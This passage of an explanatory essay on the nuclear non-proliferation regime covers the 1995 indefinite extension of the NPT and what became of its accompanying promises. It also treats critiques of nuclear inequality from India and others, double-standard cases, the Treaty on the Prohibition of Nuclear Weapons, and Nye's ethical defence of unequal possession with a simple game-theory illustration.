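- **Strengthening the Review Process** kept the five-yearly Review Conferences and added preparatory meetings in the three years before each one. These meetings had to deal with substance as well as procedure, and the conferences had to set future tasks as well as judge past conduct.
- **Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament** set goals in seven areas, from inspections to nuclear-weapon-free zones. It contained a programme of action on disarmament.
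- **The extension decision** continued the treaty indefinitely.
- **The Resolution on the Middle East** called on every state in the region to join the treaty and accept inspections, and to work for a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

The Canadian ambassador, Christopher Westdal, summed up the bargain as "permanence with accountability". States without nuclear weapons would give up their chance to vote on the treaty's future. In return, the nuclear powers would have to account for their actions more often and against a clearer standard, with meetings in four years out of every five.

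Only the extension was legally binding. Dhanapala called the decisions on reviews and principles "politically binding", and has explained that he did not mean governments could discard them when their policies changed. He believed that without these decisions, members would not have accepted permanent extension unopposed. A state that breaks a political commitment loses trust and invites criticism, but it does not break the treaty, and nothing in the package said that the extension would lapse if the promises were not kept.

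The Rotterdam participants recalled that most of the five nuclear powers wanted above all to avoid attaching conditions to the extension, and that drafters listed the three decisions on separate lines so that no one could read one as depending on another. Iran's delegate nevertheless called the result a "conditional indefinite extension" in his speech. Several states did accept permanence because of the promises, but the legal text doesn't make the extension conditional.

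States without nuclear weapons made a concession that took effect at once and that they could not take back as a group, while the nuclear powers made promises that they would carry out later, if at all. Dhanapala argues that the non-aligned states regained some of their lost leverage through the stronger reviews. Craig and colleagues reply that a review has no power to demand disarmament, and that these states had given up their only real means of extracting concessions. Their claim goes slightly too far, because members can still refuse to agree to a Review Conference document or to new obligations, such as stricter inspections. But neither step threatens anything the nuclear powers need as much as they needed the extension.

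### What happened to each promise

Switzerland, an early critic of permanence, now accepted it. It told the conference that by 2000 it expected treaties banning nuclear tests and the production of bomb material to be in force, and the five nuclear-weapon states to have agreed on a timetable for deep cuts. Craig and colleagues note that by 2024 none of this had happened. The record is somewhat more mixed when compared with what the members actually promised.

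**A test ban.** The programme of action called for a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 1996, and negotiators met that deadline. The UN General Assembly adopted the text that September, and governments began to sign it two weeks later. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear facilities have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Egypt and Iran are also among the strongest critics of the nuclear powers' record.

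The ban has still had an effect. China carried out a test within days of the extension and France resumed testing that September, but both stopped in 1996, and only North Korea has carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998. US support for a ban had also helped win votes for making the NPT permanent. Craig and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers gave up little by accepting the ban, because by then they had enough data from earlier tests to maintain their arsenals. Non-Aligned states had demanded a test ban for decades as a step towards disarmament, but it had become more useful for stopping new countries from developing weapons.

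**A treaty on bomb material.** Members called for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of talks on a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, had agreed a mandate for those talks just before the extension, but serious negotiations have never followed. The Conference works by consensus, and Pakistan, which fears being left with a smaller stock than India, has blocked the talks since 2009. Governments also disagree on whether a treaty should cover existing stocks. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce these materials for weapons, but China has not.

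**Disarmament.** The nuclear powers promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal. They refused requests from Malaysia and others for specific measures with dates, which left a promise that is difficult to break outright. The American and Russian arsenals shrank for years after 1995, but without an agreed path to elimination, and no treaty between the two countries now limits them. The thirteen steps of 2000 and the action plan of 2010 were attempts to make the promise more precise.

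**Security assurances** are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, or to help such states if they come under nuclear attack. The UN Security Council had noted national statements making these promises in resolution 984, adopted six days before the conference opened. At the conference, the treaty's members agreed only that "further steps should be considered", and they have not produced a general treaty on assurances. Some states have gained binding assurances through regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, which have protocols that the nuclear powers can join. Britain, France and the United States signed the South Pacific protocols in 1996, though the US Senate has not approved them. African states signed their own zone treaty that year, which was one of the clearer successes of the 1995 programme.

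**Inspections as a condition of supply.** The principles also stated that countries importing nuclear material or equipment under new contracts should first accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. The aim was to deny the benefits of trade to states outside the treaty. In 2005 the United States proposed nuclear cooperation with India, which keeps its weapons programme uninspected, and in 2008 the main supplier states made an exception for India. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, count the inspection condition among the commitments that suppliers later ignored. The exception gave India, which had refused to join the treaty, a benefit that members had received for joining.

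**The Middle East.** For 15 years the resolution led to almost nothing. In 2010 the members asked the UN secretary-general and the resolution's three sponsors to convene a conference on the zone in 2012, attended by all states of the region. Finland agreed to host it, and a Finnish diplomat spent months consulting governments. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place, citing conditions in the region and disagreement over the conference's terms.

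At the 2015 Review Conference, Egypt and other Arab states sought a new meeting by 1 March 2016 that no single country could block by staying away. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the plan, and the conference ended without a final document. Arab governments then went to the UN General Assembly, which could act without consensus. In 2018 it asked the secretary-general to convene yearly talks until the region agreed on a treaty. The first session met in New York in November 2019, and others have followed, but Israel and the United States have stayed away. Israel never promised to join the NPT. Arab states have used the 1995 resolution to gain both the 2010 mandate and the UN talks, so Craig and colleagues are too harsh about its politics when they call it an "unenforceable empty shell". But it has not changed the position of Israel, the only state in the region with nuclear weapons.

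**Stronger reviews.** The new preparatory meetings have taken place in every review cycle since 1997. They give members more opportunities to question the nuclear powers, but no new way to require an answer. Four of the six Review Conferences since 1995 have ended without an agreed substantive document. The 1995 conference also failed to agree on its own review of the treaty, because Western delegations saw little reason to compromise once they had secured the extension, and several non-aligned delegates felt they had already been pushed too far.

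### Did power or self-interest make the treaty permanent?

Craig and colleagues explain the result by unipolarity, a condition in which no rival can balance the strongest state. During the Cold War, a non-aligned government could resist one superpower by moving closer to the other, but this was no longer possible after the Soviet collapse. The United States now feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than it feared Moscow, because a small state with a bomb could hold off American conventional forces. It sent 25 delegates to the 1985 Review Conference and 58, led by Vice President Al Gore, to the 1995 one. On this account, the United States used its power to make permanent a regime that many members considered unjust, and gave up almost nothing in return. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, complained that diplomats who had once played "in the stadium of the Cold War" were now playing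 "in Yankee Stadium".

Rauf and Johnson, who both attended the conference, give more weight to what the other states wanted. They accept that power politics drove the campaign and that the nuclear powers applied heavy pressure, but they think most governments had decided for themselves that their security required permanence or something close to it. A state that has given up nuclear weapons has a strong interest in its neighbours doing the same, and an end date would have given those neighbours a reason to keep their options open. Repeated American approaches even irritated some governments that already agreed. Rauf had been on the delegation of Canada, which organised the sponsors of permanence, so he was hardly neutral.

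The Middle East provides some of the best evidence for the view that governments judged the extension by whether it restrained their neighbours. Egypt's ambassador objected that permanence would bind his country for ever while leaving Israel free, and Syria and Jordan made similar complaints. South Africa, whose neighbours were joining the treaty, supported permanence on the grounds that the treaty protected its security. But this explanation does not cover Indonesia, Malaysia and Nigeria, which had no nuclear-armed neighbour comparable to Israel and still objected to giving the nuclear powers an open-ended licence. They wanted the treaty to last, but on different terms.

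South Africa is also the most disputed case. Craig and colleagues argue that its need for American investment discouraged it from opposing Washington. Du Preez has found no evidence that American pressure influenced Mbeki's decision, but he reports that letters from Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell prompted the meeting at which Mbeki made it. A South African delegate asked at the time, "How do you avoid the impression that you caved in?" The unipolar explanation is hard to disprove because a state will often cast the same vote whether it agrees with a superpower or is afraid to oppose it.

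A vote would have shown how much of the support was genuine, and Malaysia and Nigeria were confident that they would have won a free one. Du Preez also doubts Canada's list of sponsors, because some delegates told him that they had signed without instructions from home. Two campaign groups surveyed the speeches and found between 63 and 73 delegations in favour of unconditional permanence and about 92 undecided or in favour of something else. Rauf and Johnson, who included support "in one way or another", counted about 80 in favour. But by 11 May Canada's draft had 111 sponsors, so at least 22 of them would have had to abandon it for it to fall short of 90 votes. Some might have preferred Mexico's draft, which Dhanapala thought attractive to many of them, but that draft would also have made the treaty permanent.

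Permanence would therefore probably have won even in a secret ballot, and pressure mostly affected what states received in return. Governments wanted the treaty to survive for their own reasons, so the threat to let it expire was never very credible. American lobbying then removed or silenced some of those who might have demanded more for giving up that threat, and the non-aligned states also weakened their position considerably by starting late. Onderco, introducing the Rotterdam discussions, describes the promises in the package as significant concessions by the main powers. But the same discussions revealed that the United States had been willing to offer stronger assurances against nuclear attack as a bargaining chip, and never had to.

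## Why do many states resent the nuclear order, and how have they responded?

Malaysia and Nigeria objected to the unequal rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and argued against making it permanent in 1995, but they lost. Indian diplomats had made the same objection in Geneva while the superpowers were still drafting the treaty, and in 1998 India carried out five nuclear tests. Most governments that share this grievance have responded less dramatically, and they disagree about how to remedy it.

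### India's objections in the 1960s

On 28 September 1967, a month after the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Indian ambassador Trivedi said he could find no balance in it between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). The platitude was the preamble's hope for disarmament, and the prohibition was Article II, which in his view stopped states without nuclear weapons from making them while giving nuclear-armed states a licence to make more. He wanted every party to stop producing nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. He thought the drafters could extend inspections to all parties simply by deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States".

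Trivedi did not see this as a trade. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967) shows that three months earlier he had told the committee that the non-aligned states wanted the same duty for everyone, not "compensation" for giving up nuclear weapons. He asked for a halt in production but did not make disarmament a condition. India's version would therefore have left existing stockpiles in place, as Trivedi acknowledged in September, but the superpowers still refused it.

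Archival evidence casts doubt on the sincerity of this campaign. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study from an Indian defence institute, reports that officials had decided against signing before the final draft reached the UN General Assembly in the spring of 1968. One of them, M.A. Husain, thought it unreasonable to expect disarmament measures in a treaty about the spread of weapons. He still advised the government to keep complaining about the growth of existing arsenals, to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". A committee of senior civil servants recommended voting for any improvements to the disarmament clauses and then declaring them insufficient. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with India among the 21 abstentions.

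These papers show that India invoked principle partly to disguise its national interest, but that does not make the principle wrong. India's national interest and its complaint about inequality also had a common source. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so the treaty would have recognised the arsenal of India's main rival while requiring India to renounce nuclear weapons.

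### "Nuclear apartheid"

Indian delegates first used the phrase "atomic apartheid" in the late 1960s to attack a proposal that the nuclear powers carry out civil nuclear explosions for other countries as a commercial service, while denying them the technology. Thirty years later, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) used a similar phrase to defend India's bomb. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, published the article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* a few months after India's nuclear tests.

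Singh's main argument was about consistency. He asked why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they made the five nuclear powers more secure. If deterrence works in the West, he wrote, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He also complained that nuclear powers faced no penalty for helping others get weapons, and accused China of helping Pakistan in violation of the NPT and the United States of tolerating it.

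Singh saw the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as decisive because it gave five countries' arsenals permanent legitimacy. He argued that India could keep its nuclear option open without using it only as long as the world had not formally accepted these weapons. The 1996 test-ban treaty then could not enter into force without India's ratification, a condition he considered coercive. The timing partly supports his account, since India prepared a nuclear test in late 1995 and dropped the plan after American satellites detected the work.

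By "apartheid" he meant different standards of security for different countries. He counted almost the whole world, apart from Africa and southern Asia, as sheltered by someone's nuclear weapons. He overstated this by placing all of Latin America under American nuclear protection. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), published by a Norwegian organisation that supports abolition, counts only 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and Canada is the only one in the Americas.

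Other South Asians rejected Singh's account at the time. In Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock*, a critic argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. India had also long called deterrence "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to the public's desire for international recognition. Singh's argument is better as a criticism of the five nuclear-weapon states than as an explanation of India's decision. His article, which has a section titled "Join the Club", called for universal disarmament or equal security.

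### Which countries seem fit to have the bomb

Academic critics have asked why people in the countries that benefit from the inequality see it as natural. According to the Oxford Political Review's *Good Uranium, Bad Uranium* (2022), the historian Shane Maddock argues that the American-led order widened the gap between Western powers and their former colonies, and that the NPT "codified nuclear apartheid".

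Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who spent years among American weapons scientists, uses the term "nuclear orientalism" for the belief that Western governments handle nuclear weapons responsibly but countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America are too immature or fanatical to be trusted with them. In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he quotes a Reagan administration official who feared that "some miserable Third World country" would use the bomb out of "desperation or incivility". He also disputes the more respectable argument that public opinion restrains democracies, noting that Britain, France and the United States all decided to build nuclear weapons without any public debate.

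Gusterson chose his quotations to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common the attitude is. Unflattering judgements are also not always prejudiced. He objects to an American analyst who attributed India's nuclear tests to domestic politics and national pride, but Indian and other South Asian opponents of the bomb made much the same accusation.

Shampa Biswas, a political scientist who wrote *Nuclear Desire* (2014), is more interested in the effects of the rules than in the intentions behind them. She told Jadaliyya, an online magazine, that in the talks over Iran's nuclear programme a group of powerful states, nearly all with arsenals they meant to keep, was using sanctions to make a poorer country give up any ambition to build its own, although the talks looked like bargaining between equals. She also draws attention to people harmed by both the five recognised nuclear-weapon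 states and their rivals, such as uranium miners and communities near the sites of more than 2,000 test explosions.

Biswas and Gusterson want to abolish nuclear weapons, and Biswas opposes an Iranian bomb. She treats India's talk of nuclear apartheid as part of its quest for nuclear status. So people who describe the order in nearly the same words can draw opposite conclusions, that every state should disarm or that one more should arm.

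### The double-standard cases

Besides the two permanent classes of states and the unkept promise on disarmament, critics object to selective enforcement. They say powerful states punish some countries and excuse others for similar conduct, a charge that has more merit in some cases than others.

Israel has an estimated 90 nuclear warheads, which it has never acknowledged. In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under international inspection, the Security Council called on it to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. Israel has not done so, and the Council has not penalized it. Jadaliyya's interview with Biswas includes the complaint that commentators constantly call Iran a rogue but hardly ever say this of Israel, which has the more capable arsenal. Israel's defenders answer that, unlike Iran, it never joined the NPT and so has broken no promise under it. That is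 a good legal answer, but India and Pakistan had not joined either, and Washington imposed sanctions on both when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Unlike them, Israel has never openly tested, and declassified American papers suggest that the American and Israeli governments intended this. In 1969 President Nixon stopped pressing Israel to join the treaty, on the understanding that it would keep its weapons out of sight.

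Defenders of the supplier states' 2008 exemption for India can point to India's agreement to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, continue its pause in testing and tighten its export controls. They also argued that India had not sold weapons technology to others, and that three decades of isolation had not disarmed it. Opponents replied that imported fuel would free India's scarce uranium for bombs, and that the eight uninspected reactors could produce plutonium for weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The suppliers had a reason to refuse, since the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But that did not address the complaint of treaty members, who had accepted full inspections for the same trade that India was allowed without them.

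In 1967 Trivedi pointed out that the draft treaty did not cover nuclear weapons stationed in other countries or the training of those countries' forces to use them. Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements, the United States still keeps about 100 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and allied pilots train to drop them. American officials argue that no transfer takes place, because American personnel control the bombs in peacetime, and that Soviet negotiators knew about the arrangement when they accepted Articles I and II. They also held that the treaty would no longer apply once a general war had begun. This last argument is the weakest, because it suspends the ban on transfers in the one situation where a transfer is likely. Russia long criticised NATO's practice, then cited it as a precedent in 2023 when it announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

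Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, Australia is to receive submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. It would be the first state without nuclear weapons to remove such fuel from routine inspection. China calls this proliferation, and Indonesia has asked for stricter rules on naval fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban naval reactors, and the standard inspection agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than explosives. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and will receive the reactors as sealed units. These precautions make a secret Australian bomb very unlikely. The precedent is more troubling, since Iran told inspectors in 2018 that it too might build naval reactors. Brazil is also planning a nuclear-powered submarine, so at least one leading developing country has an interest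 in keeping the exception.

The attacks on Iran are the most serious case because inspectors were monitoring the bombed sites. Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026. Israel has an uninspected nuclear arsenal, and the United States is one of the governments that keep the treaty's official copies.

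Defenders of the Israeli and American strikes on Iran point to its poor record. Iran hid the Natanz plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that it had broken its inspection agreement. The board made a similar finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, because Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level. Israel and the United States said that they had acted in self-defence.

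Iran had enriched to this level only after the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement that limited its programme, and the IAEA's director said in June 2025 that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Under the agency's statute, the board reports a breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The treaty does not permit individual members to bomb a site. Close scrutiny of Iran was justified, so the charge of double standards is weak as a complaint about inspections but much stronger as one about the punishment. The dispute also helped cause the 2026 Review Conference to fail.

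### Technology denial

In March 1967 the Indian government told the Parliament of India (1967) that a treaty must not impede the growth of nuclear science in developing countries. Within a decade India was the main target of restrictions that went well beyond the treaty. In May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that ran with American heavy water. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India. Leading exporters began to meet in London in 1975 and published common rules for nuclear trade in 1978. In 1992 this Nuclear Suppliers Group began to require that countries open all their nuclear activities to inspection as a condition of major sales.

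Governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group complained that its members had rewritten Article IV of the NPT, which covers peaceful nuclear technology, without consulting the buyers. The suppliers replied that Article III already forbids sales without inspections, and that India's 1974 nuclear test had just shown why the rule was needed. The group's 48 members now include Argentina, Brazil, China, Mexico and South Africa, so it is no longer purely Western.

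In 1987 seven industrial countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime to restrict exports for missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. It also affected civilian rockets, because satellite launchers and long-range missiles have much in common. In 1991 India ordered cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen stored at very low temperatures, from the Russian company Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992, and in 1993 Russia agreed to sell finished engines but not the technology. Indian engineers objected that such engines make poor weapons, because crews cannot keep them fuelled and ready for launch.

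In the 1980s, the United States also refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted and instead offered a less powerful model for weather forecasting. American officials feared that a faster machine would help India design weapons.

These refusals delayed India's heavy rockets. Its own cryogenic engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in 2014, more than twenty years after the Russian order. The refusals also held back civil nuclear power. In the 1980s India planned to have 10,000 megawatts of capacity by 2000, but it had less than 3,000, and in 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity for lack of uranium. Shortages of money and India's own engineering problems also slowed both programmes, so the refusals were only part of the cause.

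The refusals also pushed India to build its own technology. Its engineers finished a power reactor in Rajasthan without their Canadian partners and developed the design into a national series. A computing centre that the government set up in 1988 produced a supercomputer called PARAM in 1991 by linking many British-designed processors sold on the open market. India's military programme suffered less than the civil one. India tested its Agni missile in 1989, two years after the missile regime began, and its nuclear weapons in 1998.

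### Staying out, joining and disarming

India faced sanctions and decades of restricted trade for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it eventually gained both a nuclear arsenal and an exemption from the export rules. It then sought to join the groups that had excluded it. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 and applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group the same year, but that group decides by consensus and China has resisted India's entry. India once denounced the export rules as discriminatory and now helps to enforce some of them. Few other countries could do the same, because few have India's size or its usefulness to Washington as a counterweight to China.

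France and China also refused to sign in 1968. China condemned the treaty as a tool of the two superpowers, while France promised to behave as if it were a member. Both joined in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states, without having to give up any warheads. India would have had to give up much more to join.

Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 and has used its membership to press the case against Israel. It refuses to accept the IAEA's stricter voluntary inspections as long as Israel accepts none. Brazil stayed out for thirty years, and its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s. It then settled the issue with Argentina, and the two countries set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 but still contests the terms, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any stricter inspection duties until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Because the treaty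 leaves them little other leverage, both countries withhold the stricter inspections that the nuclear powers want, without reopening the question of a bomb.

South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Its motives were mixed, since it wanted to end its isolation and was about to lose power. The democratic government that followed gained the standing to shape the outcome in 1995. Singh borrowed the word "apartheid" from the history of South Africa, which drew the opposite lesson about nuclear weapons.

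### One rule for all

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the critics' attempt to establish the rule that Trivedi could not get, and it goes further than his proposal. Ritchie (2022), a political scientist at the University of York, traces it to a campaign from the late 2000s that reframed disarmament around the human consequences of nuclear war. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, and it took effect in January 2021. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, its parties may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another country's.

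The prohibition treaty has no cutoff date that lets some members keep nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state may join, but it must then destroy its arsenal within ten years, a deadline the members set in 2022. A member that hosts an ally's nuclear weapons must have them removed, report on its progress until then and declare when the removal is complete, under the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, supporters say that the treaty closes a "legal gap", because the NPT does not expressly outlaw nuclear weapons, and that it helps to carry out Article VI of the NPT.

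Ghana and Kyrgyzstan helped take the nuclear ban treaty past half of the world's states in 2025. Kyrgyzstan announced its decision at an NPT meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). Tonga joined on 7 July 2026, the ninth anniversary of the treaty's adoption, according to the United Nations' *Tonga* (2026). The treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference met from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

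Their absence is the treaty's main limit. It applies the same rules to all its members, but they had already renounced nuclear weapons, nearly all of them under the NPT. For them, the treaty mostly adds a ban on relying on another state's nuclear weapons. It also has no working system for verifying disarmament, and its members were still discussing one at the 2026 conference. They agreed there on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it.

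Opponents of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) argue that it divides governments and could undermine the NPT. Its members replied at their first review conference that the two treaties complement each other, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Jayaprakash (2017), an Indian campaigner, objected that the draft reaffirmed the NPT as the "cornerstone" of the system and so endorsed the treaty whose inequality it was supposed to correct. Most signatories did not want to weaken the NPT, partly because they value Article IV, which covers peaceful nuclear energy. *The TPNW and access to nuclear energy*, a Cambridge study, finds that most of them remain optimistic about nuclear power and could sign because the ban did not add obstacles to it. Some Pacific states that suffered from nuclear testing oppose nuclear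 energy as well.

The Global South is also divided over the ban. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts all 54 African states as supporters, and about three-quarters of the states in the Americas and in Oceania are full parties. India, Pakistan, China, Argentina and Micronesia oppose it. The Marshall Islands, which took all nine nuclear-armed states to court over disarmament, remains undecided.

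## Can an unequal rule still be justified?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons applies one rule to all its members, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. Most governments can therefore choose only between the unequal rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and no general rule at all. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, defended the unequal rules in a 1985 article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". He returned to the moral question in a Taipei Times (2005) column published during that year's Review Conference.

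### Nye's defence of unequal possession

Nye agrees that it would be best if nobody had invented the bomb, but he doubts that anyone can now undo the invention. If every state promised to disarm, some might cheat, and the successful cheats would probably be secretive dictatorships. North Korea and Libya both worked on nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT.

Nye's main argument is that a new arsenal endangers other people. If North Korea's gamble endangered only North Koreans, he writes, the choice might be its own. But one state's bomb can prompt its rivals to build theirs, as happened with China, India and Pakistan. Each new arsenal also adds to the chance of an accident and gives terrorists another place to look for a weapon. He rejects the "porcupine theory", which holds that no country would dare to attack in a world full of nuclear weapons, because it assumes that leaders are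 always rational.

He adds that most states stay in the treaty out of self-interest. Inspections make them less afraid that their neighbours are cheating, and American guarantees have persuaded allies that they do not need their own bombs.

Moving quickly to equality could be dangerous, whether more states seek the bomb or those that have it disarm. Nye's *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) describes a "valley of vulnerability" in which a state close to having a bomb may be less secure than before it started pursuing one. The attacks on Iran's enrichment plants fit this description. Rapid disarmament is also risky, because an aggressor might take advantage of rivals that disarmed first. Nye therefore thinks that Article VI requires prompt disarmament only if that would make the world more stable.

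He does not give the nuclear powers a blank cheque. In the 2005 column he suggests that impartial people could accept unequal possession on certain conditions:

- The owners keep nuclear weapons only for self-defence.
- They take special steps to make the use of these weapons less likely.
- They use them to help preserve the independence of all states, and never to build empires.
- They reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit.

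In 2005 Nye thought the NPT came close to meeting these conditions. That is much harder to argue now. Nye wrote in 2023 that Russia had used nuclear threats to deter Western responses to its invasion of Ukraine, which violates the conditions on self-defence and on other states' independence. The number of usable warheads is also rising again.

Nye's wish to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons gradually is important to his argument, because an unequal order that lowers the risk of nuclear war over time is much easier to defend than one that merely holds it steady. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who calculated that if the yearly risk keeps falling by the same proportion, the total risk over all time stays limited. If the risk is 1 per cent this year and falls by a tenth every year, the total is about 10 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.1). If it instead stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at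 least one nuclear war within a century is about 63 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and Nye warns that the risk in one year affects the next, since leaders learn from their scares.

If the nuclear powers fail Nye's conditions, his case for letting the five keep their arsenals fails, but his case against new arsenals survives because another bomb would still endanger third parties. Gary Bass, a Princeton scholar of international politics, reaches a similar conclusion using a different test in *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020). He proposes that a state could justify acquiring the bomb only in self-defence against a radical enemy, after trying every reasonable alternative, and while working to disarm again swiftly. He concludes that most arguments for new arsenals fail this test, and that many of the established nuclear powers fail it too.

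### Two neighbours and a distant power

A simple example shows how states without nuclear weapons can gain from an unequal treaty. Two rival neighbours, North and South, have no nuclear weapons, and a distant power has them whatever the neighbours do. The scores below are invented and show the case with no treaty. Each cell gives North's score and then South's, and higher is better.

| | South abstains | South builds |
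|---|---|---|
| **North abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **North builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

North does better by building, whether or not South builds. It scores 4 instead of 3 if South abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if South builds. South faces the same choice, so both build and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if neither had built.

Under an unequal treaty, the neighbours renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while the distant power keeps its arsenal. The inspections and lower status reduce each neighbour's score by 1 point, so abstaining together is worth 2. A neighbour that cheats will probably be caught, and the penalties take away another 3 points. If it cheats while the other complies, it scores 0 (4 − 1 − 3), compared with 2 for complying. If the other cheats, it scores −3 by cheating too, compared with −1 for complying. Both neighbours therefore abstain, and both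 prefer the unequal treaty, which gives them 2, to no treaty, which gives them 1.

Bass notes that people who demand consistency rank the outcomes differently. They think it best if nobody has nuclear weapons, second best if everybody does, and worst if only their rivals or the dominant powers do. The example shows why a government might prefer the third outcome to the second. If everybody has nuclear weapons, South has them too, and that may be worse for North than an armed power far away.

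This does not make the treaty fair. Suppose the distant power scores 8 with the unequal treaty and 2 without any treaty, because armed neighbours could defy it or drag it into a war. A reciprocal treaty would bind the neighbours in the same way but also make the distant power accept inspections and cut its arsenal. Those obligations would lower its score to 4, but they would also make a great-power war less likely, which would raise each neighbour's score by 2.

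| Arrangement | North | South | Distant power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unequal treaty | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Reciprocal treaty | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three states prefer either treaty to no treaty. North's acceptance of the unequal treaty therefore cannot show that the terms are fair, because North would also have accepted much better terms. If scores can be compared between states, which is a large simplification, each treaty creates 8 more points in total than no treaty. The distant power gets 6 of those points under the unequal treaty and 2 under the reciprocal one.

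The distant power has the most to lose without a treaty, so the neighbours could in principle hold out for better terms. But they would have to trust each other to hold out together, and if they failed they would face an arms race among themselves. States without nuclear weapons had much the same problem in 1995.

The example also assumes that the dangerous neighbour joins the treaty and that the nuclear power is far away. If South stays outside and builds, North scores −1 by complying and would do better to build as well. Egypt has roughly this complaint about Israel, though it still benefits from the restraint of its other neighbours.

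Ukraine, which borders nuclear-armed Russia, returned its Soviet warheads to Russia under a 1994 agreement in which Russia, Britain and the United States gave assurances about its borders. Russia later invaded. Nye (2022) still argued that all countries would gain more in the long term from a strong non-proliferation system than from their own arsenals. He may be right that keeping the warheads would not have saved Ukraine, since they were not ready to use and might have brought Russian intervention sooner. But his general claim is too broad, because some states have more dangerous neighbours than others.

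### Consent, permanence and need

Defenders of the NPT can answer that nearly every state chose to join. This matters, but a state can consent to a rule because the alternative is worse, as North does in the example. A tenant who signs an expensive lease during a housing shortage owes the rent but can still complain that the landlord exploited the shortage. American pressure in 1995 further weakens the consent to extending the treaty permanently, even if most governments would have wanted it to continue anyway.

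Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, distinguishes two kinds of grievance. Complaints about procedural justice concern how the rules work, including the use of inspectors for non-proliferation but not for disarmament. Complaints about distributive justice concern who gets the security and the technology, and who makes the sacrifices. Consent answers the procedural complaints better than the distributive ones, but it does not fully answer either.

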